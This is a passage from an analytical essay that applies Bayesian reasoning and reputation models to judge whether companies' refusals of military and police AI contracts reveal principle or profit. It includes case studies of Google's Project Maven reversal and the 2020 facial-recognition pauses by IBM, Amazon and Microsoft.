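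Competitors' decisions give a rough indication of what a profit-led lab would have done in the refusing lab's place, which nobody can observe directly. If one in four competitors refused a similar offer, 25 percent is a reasonable first estimate of how often a profit-led lab would refuse. That is probably a little high, since some of those competitors may have refused on principle. The estimate also needs adjusting for differences in the labs' businesses, because a lab that sells chatbots to the public has more to gain from public approval than one that sells software to arms manufacturers. It also needs adjusting for the order of the offers, because a customer left short of suppliers by one refusal may offer the next lab more.

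### Judging the decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out when they judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked undergraduates to judge other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, yet the outcome still affected their ratings. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found the bias.

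*Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, distinguishes this outcome bias from hindsight bias, the tendency to think that what happened was foreseeable all along. Hindsight bias is probably the bigger problem when judging refusals. If a refusal attracts many new users, observers may assume that executives had counted on them. If the government retaliates, observers may assume that executives knew it would and refused anyway.

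Suppose the executives saw a one-in-ten chance of a $500 million penalty. The expected penalty was $50 million, and that figure belongs in C whether or not the penalty arrives. Observers may credit the lab with sacrificing $500 million if it does, or conclude that the lab risked nothing if it doesn't. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September 2026, months after the company's refusal (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). When Anthropic refused, it could have weighed the risk of such a ruling, but it couldn't have known how the court would rule.

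Budgets, forecasts and messages from the time are better evidence of what a lab expected. A court released emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), they show that the dispute was about guardrails on the AI, not access to it. Even private messages need some caution, since executives in a dispute know that a court may read them.

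### When a lab had several motives

A refusal may have more than one cause, and learning about one cause should change how likely the others seem. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary island where three kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. A patient with the fever has reason to suspect all three. If a test shows an infected bite from the first kind, the patient should think bites from the others less likely, because the fever no longer needs another explanation. This inference is called explaining away. If the test instead rules out the first kind, the others become more likely. In experiments, people do explain away, but less strongly than they should.

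A lab might refuse a contract because of its scruples or because refusing is rewarded. Suppose again that 30 percent of labs are principled. A principled lab would refuse a certain contract whatever the reward, while a profit-led lab would refuse only if the reward for refusing were large, which the observer thinks is as likely as not. The refusal alone raises the observer's belief that the lab is principled to 46 percent. If the observer then learns that half the engineers had threatened to resign if the lab signed, which would have been enough to make any lab refuse, that belief should fall back to 30 percent. If the observer learns instead that there was no large reward for refusing, it should rise to 100 percent.

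An observer who finds that the lab had a sufficient commercial motive should stop counting the refusal as evidence of principle, but should keep any earlier reasons for thinking the lab might be principled. A defender who ignores the engineers' threat stays at 46 percent, which is too high. A critic who treats the threat as proof that the lab had no scruples drops to zero, which is even further from the right answer.

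Cruz and colleagues add that explaining away weakens when the causes tend to occur together, and can even reverse. It is plausible that they do at labs, because engineers who would resign over a weapons contract probably prefer to work at a principled lab. If 80 percent of principled labs face a threat of resignations, against 40 percent of profit-led labs, the refusal raises belief that the lab is principled to 52 percent, and news of the threat lowers it only to 46 percent. But a lab can also attract idealistic staff with good advertising, so the staff's ideals may be only weakly linked to the lab's.

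### Public refusals and quiet acceptances

Labs have good reason to announce refusals and say little about the controversial contracts they accept. Suppose a lab receives three similar offers, announces that it has refused one and quietly accepts the other two. With the original figures, the refusal multiplies the odds by 4 and each acceptance divides them by 4. An observer who knew about all three decisions would end with a probability of about 10 percent, while one who heard only the announcement would end with 63 percent.

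An observer who suspects this kind of selection can allow for it. Suppose a lab receives ten offers and decides on each independently. A principled lab is almost certain to refuse at least one, but a profit-led lab with a 20 percent chance of refusing each offer still has an 89 percent chance of refusing at least one. Learning only that the lab refused at least one of the ten should therefore raise the observer's belief that it is principled from 30 percent to about 32 percent.

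Rosenstock makes the related point that the meaning of a signal depends as much on the messages a sender did not send as on the one it did. Silence about controversial contracts is therefore evidence too, though usually very weak, because most silent labs had nothing to refuse. If a lab has a 10 percent chance of receiving such an offer in a given year and always announces a refusal, a year without an announcement should lower an observer's confidence in its values from 30 percent to about 29. Silence is stronger evidence when outsiders know that a customer approached every large lab.

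A collection of famous refusals overstates how often labs refuse because it leaves out the requests they accepted. Procurement records, leaks and court filings reveal some of these acceptances.

### From one scruple to another

A lab's refusal of one act is evidence about its other values only to the extent that labs with one scruple tend to have others. Suppose half of the labs with a strong aversion to weapons work also have a strong aversion to manipulative advertising, compared with a fifth of the other labs. If an observer's confidence that a lab is averse to weapons work rises from 30 to 63 percent, their confidence that it is averse to manipulative advertising should rise only from 29 to 39 percent.

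A refusal might better predict how a lab will respond to similar requests. A lab that refuses to help one government spy on its citizens would be somewhat more likely to refuse another government. Its stated reason also matters. A lab that objected because the technology was unreliable may accept the same work once the technology improves, while one that objected to surveillance itself should still refuse.

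### Reputations built to be spent

A profit-led lab may refuse because a refusal changes what people expect of it. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person with unknown motives. Reliable behaviour builds trust, and in some situations the trusted person eventually benefits from exploiting that trust.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how long a pretence can last. In their model, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. Each decides whether to enter the market, and the chain decides whether to fight those that do. A weak chain loses money by fighting, while a strong one prefers to fight. If everyone knew that the chain was weak, it would have no reason to fight the last competitor, since there would be nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last competitor would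 then be pointless too, because it couldn't deter the last one, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

A small doubt about whether the chain is weak is enough to stop this unravelling. If a competitor would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight, it stays out whenever it thinks the chance that the chain is strong is above (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of encounters left, including its own. With ten left, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep it out. With the same chance and more than ten left, even a weak chain would be certain to fight anyone who entered, because giving way once would show that it was weak, and every later competitor would then enter.

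Strong and weak chains would both fight early on, so fighting then would not make the chain look any stronger. If competitors start out thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain is strong, they still think so when three encounters remain. From then on, a weak chain sometimes gives in, so a fight is evidence that the chain is strong. Competitors raise their estimate to one in four after one fight and to one in two after another. In the final encounter, a weak chain always gives in.

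If refusing an offer is like fighting a competitor, a profit-led lab with years of valuable trust ahead of it may refuse small temptations as reliably as a principled lab would. A long record of refusals would then be weak evidence of a lab's type. Customers could still rely on the profit-led lab until trust became less valuable to it or someone offered enough to make up for losing that trust. The lab's type might therefore not matter to a hospital signing a three-year contract, but it should matter a great deal to a legislator deciding whether the lab needs regulation for the next twenty years.

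Companies rarely know which encounter will be their last, but an impending sale, looming bankruptcy or a lead so large that customers can't leave could have a similar effect. In the model, a weak chain that cares little about the future gives in to its first challenger, so a short-sighted chain that fights is probably strong. This also suggests that refusals by labs in urgent need of money are especially informative.

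In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors see everything the chain does. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) surveys models in which customers see only imperfect signs of a firm's effort. An ordinary firm in these models can earn a reputation for always working hard, but it is tempted to cut corners now and then, and customers eventually become almost certain that it is ordinary. A false reputation is therefore likely to fade, though this could take longer than any one customer's dealings with the firm.

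### When the lab changes, or its position does

A sincere refusal can also be a poor guide to the future. Patell and Guest give a formula for type shift, the possibility that the hidden trait changes after the signal. Suppose a state has convinced a rival that it is restrained, but has a probability p of becoming aggressive later. The rival should then assign probability 1 − p to the state staying restrained. If the rival would lose c in an early war and V if exploited later, it should hold off from war only if p is no greater than c/V.

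The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose a refusal has raised an observer's belief that a lab is principled to 63 percent, and a principled lab has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming profit-led. If no lab changes in the other direction, that belief should fall to 37 percent after five years. The c/V comparison helps a customer decide whether to rely on the lab. If a betrayal would cost a hospital $50 million and a safer supplier would cost an extra $5 million, the hospital should use the lab only if it puts the chance of betrayal at 10 percent or less. If any profit-led lab would betray it, a refusal that raises belief from 30 to 63 percent is evidence, but it doesn't change the hospital's decision because the chance of betrayal is still well above 10 percent.

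Patell and Guest's other difficulty is power shift, which can change how strong the temptation is. A state's conduct while others can punish it may not show what it would do once advanced AI had made it too powerful to punish. Sums of money that seem large today could also become trivial if AI made the state much richer. The two problems can reinforce each other, because leaders may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

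Type shift may be an even greater problem for companies than for states, because investors can gain votes and a buyer can replace a whole board at once. Google, for example, later reversed its position on military work. Power shift is usually milder for companies. As a lab grows, it attracts larger offers and may depend less on the goodwill of any one group, so it may accept work it once refused even though its values haven't changed.

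Patell and Guest doubt that concern for its reputation would restrain a dominant state that had outgrown the international system. Even a very large company, however, normally remains subject to the law, so a court can still enforce a penalty clause against one that has outgrown its competitors. Binding commitments are therefore more useful for predicting a lab's conduct than a superpower's, unless the lab's technology makes it too powerful for courts to control. Patell and Guest also favour continuing diplomacy, partly because it supplies fresh evidence of a state's aims. For a lab, fresh evidence would be another refusal under new leadership or when it had more to lose.

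### Questions to ask about a refusal

1. What net cost did the lab expect when it decided? The answer depends on how likely the sale was, how profitable it would have been, and what penalties and rewards executives could foresee. It also helps to compare the loss with the lab's income at the time, since a struggling lab may need the money more.

2. Who paid, and who gained? A chief executive who owns 2 percent of a company bears only $1.6 million of an $80 million loss, but may receive most of the praise. If investors bore the rest unwillingly, they may not allow a second refusal.

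3. Which other motives were present, and would any of them have been enough? Legal risk, an unfinished product or a staff revolt could each lead a profit-led lab to refuse. A motive that would have made refusing only slightly more attractive explains away much less.

4. How did the refusal become public, and what did the lab accept in the meantime? A refusal that a lab advertised needs checking against its other contracts, including sales through partners.

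5. What did competitors do with a comparable offer? If they accepted it, a profit-led lab probably would have too, unless the refusing lab stood to gain much more from its customers or staff.

6. Did the refusal last? It is stronger evidence if the lab kept to it after the publicity faded, the leadership changed or the price rose, and weaker if going back would have been embarrassing or impossible anyway.

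## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google gave up a military AI contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. We can therefore compare what the refusal seemed to show about Google's values with what the company did later.

### The contract and the revolt

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage, which helps analysts find targets. Google joined it in 2017 through the contractor ECS Federal, on terms that required both sides to agree to any press release. Journalists uncovered the deal in March 2018.

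Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, of a total of $25 million to $30 million. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept treated that figure as Google's future revenue, but Black may have meant the budget for the whole programme. In that case, Google would have received $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept the same share.

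Black also linked Maven to JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and was delighted that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification. R, the revenue at stake in the refusal model, was therefore probably much larger than the Maven contract's face value. A larger R makes the later refusal more impressive and the original acceptance less damning. If R was only $15 million, refusing cost Google little, and the executives who signed in 2017 had shown they wouldn't give up even that much to avoid the work.

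About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the petition asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy renouncing warfare technology. On 1 June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract.

Days later, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue: weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to do more harm than good, and uses that violate international law and human rights. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

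Google did not break with Maven completely either. It worked on the contract until March 2019, when the contract expired. According to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), the company taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

### Whose scruple was it?

Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Her explanation was commercial, but a spokesperson gave the New York Times an ethical one, saying that the principles Google was drafting ruled out the use of AI in weaponry.

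The 2017 emails also suggest that executives were worried about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, then the cloud unit's chief scientist, warned that the contract would be "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect Google's positive image. The published messages are about how to present the deal, not whether to do the work. But they come from one leaked email chain, and executives may have raised ethical doubts elsewhere.

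In the refusal model, keeping staff is part of B, the reward for refusing. Suppose one in twenty of the petitioners, or 200 people, would have left if Google had renewed the contract, and each departure would have cost $500,000 in recruitment and delays. Keeping them would have been worth $100 million, several times the value of the existing contract and not far below what Google might have earned each year from a larger one. Google also had to protect its image with consumers and future recruits. Executives with no objection to drone targeting could therefore easily have made the same decision.

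The refusal is therefore better evidence of the engineers' values and bargaining power than of the executives' values. The dozen who resigned gave up well-paid jobs, which they would have had little reason to do if they were indifferent to the work. If the engineers count as part of the company, it is fair to say that Google was averse to weapons work in 2018. But its future conduct depended on how long the engineers kept their power.

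Amazon had been a contender for the contract, and Palantir, a defence contractor, eventually took it over. Their interest would normally suggest that a profit-led lab would have accepted the work too, but Google was facing an unusually large employee revolt. According to Tom's Hardware, Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme. That growth doesn't make Google's sacrifice more impressive, because its executives could not have foreseen it.

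### What Google turned down under its principles

The best argument for taking Google's refusal seriously is that its principles later affected other business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for the JEDI contract. Firstpost quotes two reasons for the withdrawal. Google couldn't be sure the contract would fit its AI principles, and parts of the work required government certifications it lacked.

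JEDI was a much bigger contract than Maven, but Google was unlikely to win it. Amazon was the favourite, and both Amazon and Microsoft had higher security clearances. If Google's executives put their chance of winning at one in twenty, withdrawing from the $1 billion-a-year contract meant giving up an expected $50 million a year in revenue, and less in profit. Google's missing certifications alone might have made any company withdraw. Google also said it could have supported parts of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed joint bids, so its objection did not extend to the whole project.

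Decisions that no petition had demanded are better evidence of Google's values. Reuters (2021) reported that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously in October 2020 against building a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. They feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat old discrimination. Google's cloud unit thought such systems could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and it now ruled out all such deals until someone solved the discrimination problem. Google also blocked 13 planned additions to a tool that reads emotions from faces.

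The lending decision remained private for almost a year, so Google probably didn't make it to win public praise, although its own ethics staff eventually described it to Reuters. The legal risks of discriminatory lending might also have deterred a lab driven by profit, and a company that objects to biased lending may still be willing to build weapons. But these decisions show that the principles cost Google sales even when its staff were not protesting.

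But nothing outside the company enforced the principles. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Pichai didn't specify how Google would be accountable for following them, and in the announcement Google promised "a willingness to adapt our approach". Staying out of weapons work was an installment cost, which Google could stop incurring whenever it was prepared to face the criticism.

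### The pledge disappears

The list of forbidden applications was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to Jewish World Review. On 4 February Google announced new principles without it. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's main AI unit (Google DeepMind), and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, saying that AI had become much more widespread, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that companies based in democracies needed to serve government and national security clients.

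Hassabis later said in an interview that Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 text, in which Google promised to weigh benefits against risks in all its AI work but also ruled out weapons in a separate list, with no exception for beneficial ones.

The stated reasons are compatible with a sincere change of mind. An executive who sincerely opposed weapons work in 2018 may have stopped opposing it after coming to believe that democracies need better weapons to survive. But national security clients also pay well, so a lab motivated by profit could have published the same post.

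### The Pentagon agreements

In July 2025 Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed similar ones. Documents in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decisions. Google also agreed to brief officials on adversaries' use of AI and run seminars on using AI responsibly.

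That December, the Pentagon chose a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million staff. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of daily users by the following June.

The agreement most relevant to the 2018 pledge came on 27 April 2026, when Google allowed the Pentagon to use its models for classified work, which can include mission planning and choosing targets. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, but it relays another outlet's report based on one unnamed source. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who confirmed the deal, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)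 cites a source who confirmed the central phrase, "all lawful use".

According to Reuters, the Pentagon may use Google's AI models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust their safety settings and filters if the government asks. Both sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

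In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that OpenAI's agreement seemed to include some contractual guarantee against domestic mass surveillance and Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the unpublished clauses might undermine that guarantee. The Google documents released to The Intercept contain no section on oversight, but the outlet is still waiting for those on Google's classified work.

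Google says it still believes AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It told Reuters that giving the government access to its commercial models, on standard industry terms, was a responsible way to support national security. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

Google has also turned down some military work since dropping the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry was one of those selected. Google cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware, citing internal records, reports that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Google may still distinguish between selling general-purpose models and building a particular weapon. The Next Web points out that this distinction may be meaningless on classified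 networks. A general-purpose model can also help choose targets, and Google may never find out that it did.

### The attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried for two months to prevent the classified deal. He expected management to tolerate losing a hundred ordinary researchers, but not a few people who would be very hard to replace. The most important of these was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

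By Turner's account, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that allowed such weapons or mass surveillance. Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner saw no sign that he had threatened to leave Google. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and created a seven-member body to review defence contracts. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it. Senior managers kept saying that Google wouldn't sign such a deal, and Turner resigned when it did.

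Outsiders can't check much of this account because Turner chose not to quote private conversations. Turner believes Dean never threatened to quit, but infers this from the lack of binding limits in the contract. Other evidence supports the broader claim that staff had lost influence. Nolan reports that almost 600 employees had signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed within days of the agreement, compared with 4,000 petitioners in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

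At least one other employee, a director, resigned over the Pentagon contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.

### What an observer should have believed

Suppose an observer in early 2018 thought there was a 30 percent chance that Google's executives were principled about weapons. The table shows how that estimate changes after each later event. The percentages are rough guesses, and each row takes the earlier ones into account.

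| Event | Chance if principled | Chance if profit-led | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google gives up Maven, 2018 | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| It withdraws from JEDI, 2018 | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| It drops the weapons pledge, 2025 | 50% | 80% | 29% |
| It leaves the drone contest, 2026 | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| It signs the classified deal, 2026 | 70% | 95% | 29% |

With these guesses, the observer ends up almost exactly where they started. The most important figure is the 70 percent in the first row, the chance that a profit-led lab would give up Maven. An observer who overlooked the staff revolt might have put that chance at only 20 percent, and would then have gone from 30 percent to about 66 percent after the first refusal. That would have been a mistake even if Google had never gone back to weapons work, because the petition and Greene's explanation were already public in June 2018.

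The same evidence supported a more useful prediction, that Google would avoid weapons work for as long as its engineers could make that work difficult for the company. A customer or official who relied on that prediction would have had reason to reconsider whether Google would keep avoiding such work as staff lost influence, well before Google dropped the pledge.

### Why the refusal did not last

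A change of leadership explains little of the reversal, since Pichai was chief executive in both 2018 and 2026. The cloud business changed heads, but Greene, who ran it in 2018, had attributed the refusal to the backlash and not to any objection to the work. A type shift, meaning a change in Google's values, remains possible because the same executives may have changed their minds as the world became more dangerous.

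Incentives changed far more. By 2026 Google had a large Pentagon business to protect, its staff had less power, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so signing the classified deal carried less stigma. Refusing had also become riskier, since the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits. Even a lab with a strong aversion to weapons work might have signed under those conditions, so the deal is only modest evidence that Google's executives had no scruples.

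The removal of the pledge is stronger evidence because Google was under less pressure. It dropped the list a year before the Pentagon threatened to punish a supplier for keeping restrictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher who had left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the new administration would treat it badly, but he said he had no inside information. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract the same size as Google's in July 2025 with its own restrictions, so Google could probably have kept a narrower pledge without losing its contract. It could, for instance, have kept ruling out autonomous weapons without human oversight, which it says it still opposes. Google removed the whole list, which suggests that by 2025 its executives would give up very little to keep even a limited ban.

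## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft on police facial recognition, 2020

Google gave up Project Maven because of a revolt inside the company. Two years later, in May 2020, police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man. Protests spread across the United States, and public anger about policing put pressure on several technology companies. Within four days in June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces.

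Police can use the software to match a suspect's photograph against a database of mugshots. Critics feared mass surveillance and racial profiling, and they had evidence that the software misidentified women and people of colour more often than white men. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found this in 2018 in systems from IBM, Microsoft and a third company, according to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020).

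### What each company gave up

IBM acted first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the sponsors of a police reform bill in Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. But the full letter, reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, contains no promise to stop supplying the police. Krishna proposed a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition.

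Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is its image analysis service. Amazon gave barely any ethical reason for the moratorium. It said that governments should regulate the technology and that a year might give Congress time to do so, but it did not say that police use was wrong.

The next day, an interviewer at an online event asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether the company would take a stand, according to Fox News' *Following Amazon, Microsoft will no longer sell facial-recognition software to police* (2020). Smith replied that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a law "grounded in human rights" to govern it.

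| Company | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | marketing, selling and updating general-purpose facial recognition, for all customers | support for existing clients, and any system it did not consider general-purpose |
| Amazon | police use of its facial recognition, for one year | use by groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft | sales to US police departments until a federal law exists | foreign police, and other technology for American police |

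According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* (2020), neither Amazon nor Microsoft had confirmed by the following week whether its limits covered federal agencies such as the FBI. Some coverage also overstated the commitments. In *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, Vanian (2020) described all three companies as barring police from their technology, which IBM had not done.

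### How much business was at stake

IBM does not publish its revenue from facial recognition, but The Express Tribune cites a CNBC report that it was not significant. A Morningstar analyst quoted by The Nation Thailand expected little financial effect on a company worth $105 billion. IBM was also behind its competitors. Verdict reports that it couldn't match their collections of images. *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias*, from Consumer Reports, puts the error rate of IBM's software at almost 35 percent for darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. By leaving, IBM avoided the investment it would have needed to catch up.

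Leaving the facial recognition market also reduced IBM's legal risk. Facebook had agreed in January 2020 to pay $550 million to settle a case under an Illinois law on biometric data. If leaving lowered IBM's chance of a similar settlement by one percentage point, it saved IBM an expected $5.5 million. The case concerned Facebook's own users, so it is a better guide to the risks of IBM's whole facial recognition business than to the risks of selling to police.

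Amazon's police customers paid very little. The Daily Herald reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had spent about $700 to upload its first large batch of photographs and then about $7 a month on searches. At that rate, 1,000 police forces would pay $84,000 a year. *What Andy Jassy's ascension to CEO means for Amazon's AI initiatives* (Wiggers, 2021) quotes a 2020 interview in which Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, said the company did not have a large number of police customers. Amazon may have hoped that they would search far more images or buy other cloud services. But even if each force spent a hundred times as much, 1,000 of them would bring in only $8.4 million a year.

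Microsoft gave up no current sales, because it did not supply facial recognition to any American police department, as Smith acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). It did give up possible future sales, which are harder to value.

The companies had much more to gain than usual by acting that week. IBM pleased members of Congress who were writing legislation that could affect its business. About 250 Microsoft employees had reportedly just signed a letter asking the company to end its police contracts. At Amazon, Jassy had publicly condemned the killing of Black people while his division sold Rekognition to police, an embarrassing contradiction that The Intercept (2020) pointed out a week before the pause.

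All three companies therefore probably gained more than they lost from their decisions. The lost profit was small or still hypothetical, and each company could expect some combination of praise, calmer staff and less legal or political trouble. Executives may have expected the police market to grow much larger, but Amazon had paused for only a year, and IBM and Microsoft had left themselves ways to return.

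Suppliers that depended on this market had much more to lose. Clearview AI, for example, had recently decided to work only with government bodies, so it would have lost much of its business if it had done the same as Amazon, which gave up almost nothing.

When a company would lose so little revenue by refusing, continuing to sell can reveal more about its values than stopping. In June 2018, Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement (Gray, 2018). Amazon kept selling it for two more years, although stopping would have cost very little directly. In early 2020 Jassy was still arguing that it would be wrong to deny police the technology on the assumption that they would abuse it. Amazon may have feared that giving in would encourage further demands, since the same employees also wanted it to stop hosting Palantir. If so, it had more to lose by refusing than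 the police revenue. If not, Amazon must have had almost no aversion to police use of Rekognition, perhaps because its executives sincerely thought the technology did more good than harm.

### Three refusals are weaker evidence than one

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their refusals within one week. Each refusal makes it more likely that the reward for refusing was high enough to persuade almost any company, so the three together are weaker evidence of a change in the industry's values than they appear.

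Suppose an observer thinks that each company, independently, has a 30 percent chance of being principled. When the rewards for refusing are ordinary, a principled company would refuse 60 percent of the time and a profit-led one 10 percent. When the rewards are unusually high, those figures rise to 95 and 90 percent. Before the first announcement, the observer thinks the two cases are equally likely.

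| Refusals so far | Chance that rewards are unusually high | Chance that IBM is principled |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 30% |
| IBM | 79% | 40% |
| IBM and Amazon | 93% | 34% |
| all three | 98% | 32% |

IBM's refusal looks like weaker evidence of its values after Amazon's and Microsoft's, even though nothing about IBM has changed. The other two refusals suggest that the rewards for refusing were unusually high, which could explain IBM's refusal whatever its values. If the observer had known that the rewards were ordinary, IBM's refusal would have raised the estimate to 72 percent.

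The companies faced different pressures, however, because each announcement made it more awkward for the remaining companies to stay silent. IBM announced first, so it had less reason to expect a reward than Amazon and Microsoft did. An IBM representative told Axios that the company had made its decision over several months and had already informed customers (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). If so, the protests explain the timing of IBM's announcement but not the decision itself. The small size of the business is still an adequate commercial explanation for that decision.

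The timing casts more doubt on Amazon's motives than on IBM's or Microsoft's. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon will pause use of facial recognition software by police* (2020) called the pause a major change of course for one of the technology's most strident defenders. The evidence of racial bias was already well known, so the main change was in the public mood. Some advocacy groups dismissed the pause as a "public relations stunt", according to Thorbecke's *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (2020).

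### Microsoft's refusal in California

Microsoft had turned down a police customer more than a year earlier, when it had less to gain. In April 2019 Smith said the company had recently refused to put facial recognition in the cars and body cameras of a California law enforcement agency. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*, the agency wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over. The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019) reports that Microsoft concluded officers would wrongly detain more women and minorities, because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men.

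This refusal is better evidence of Microsoft's values than its pledge in 2020. Microsoft turned away a real customer, and no nationwide protests made refusing unusually attractive. But Smith did not name the agency or the price, so outsiders can't estimate what Microsoft gave up. He also disclosed the refusal himself, while Microsoft was presenting itself as an advocate of regulation. And a system that led police to detain the wrong people could have brought lawsuits and terrible publicity. If a principled company would have refused 80 percent of the time and a profit-led one 50 percent, the refusal should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that Microsoft is principled from 30 to 41 percent.

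Microsoft's other decisions suggest that its objection was narrow. Smith said it had also refused to install facial recognition across the capital of an authoritarian country, but it sold the technology to an American prison, which Weiss (2019) describes as a more self-contained setting. From at least September 2017 to November 2018, it tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal police agency. Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly tried to sell facial recognition tech to the DEA* describes demonstrations, training sessions and a pilot. The agency decided not to buy, partly because of public concern about the FBI's use of such data.

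Smith disclosed the California refusal himself, but the public learned about the sales effort from emails the ACLU published in June 2020, a week after Microsoft's pledge. FedScoop reported that when an interviewer then asked for a firm answer on federal agencies, Smith said only that none currently used the technology and that Microsoft wouldn't provide it where it would lead to bias.

### Amazon and Microsoft keep their bans

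Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, as ACLU (2021) noted, and gave no explanation, according to Computer Weekly. The protests had died down by then, so the extension is slightly better evidence of Amazon's values than the original announcement. But there was still very little money in selling to police, and resuming sales would have brought the critics back. The ban was also useful to Amazon, which presented it to shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement as part of a responsible approach to AI.

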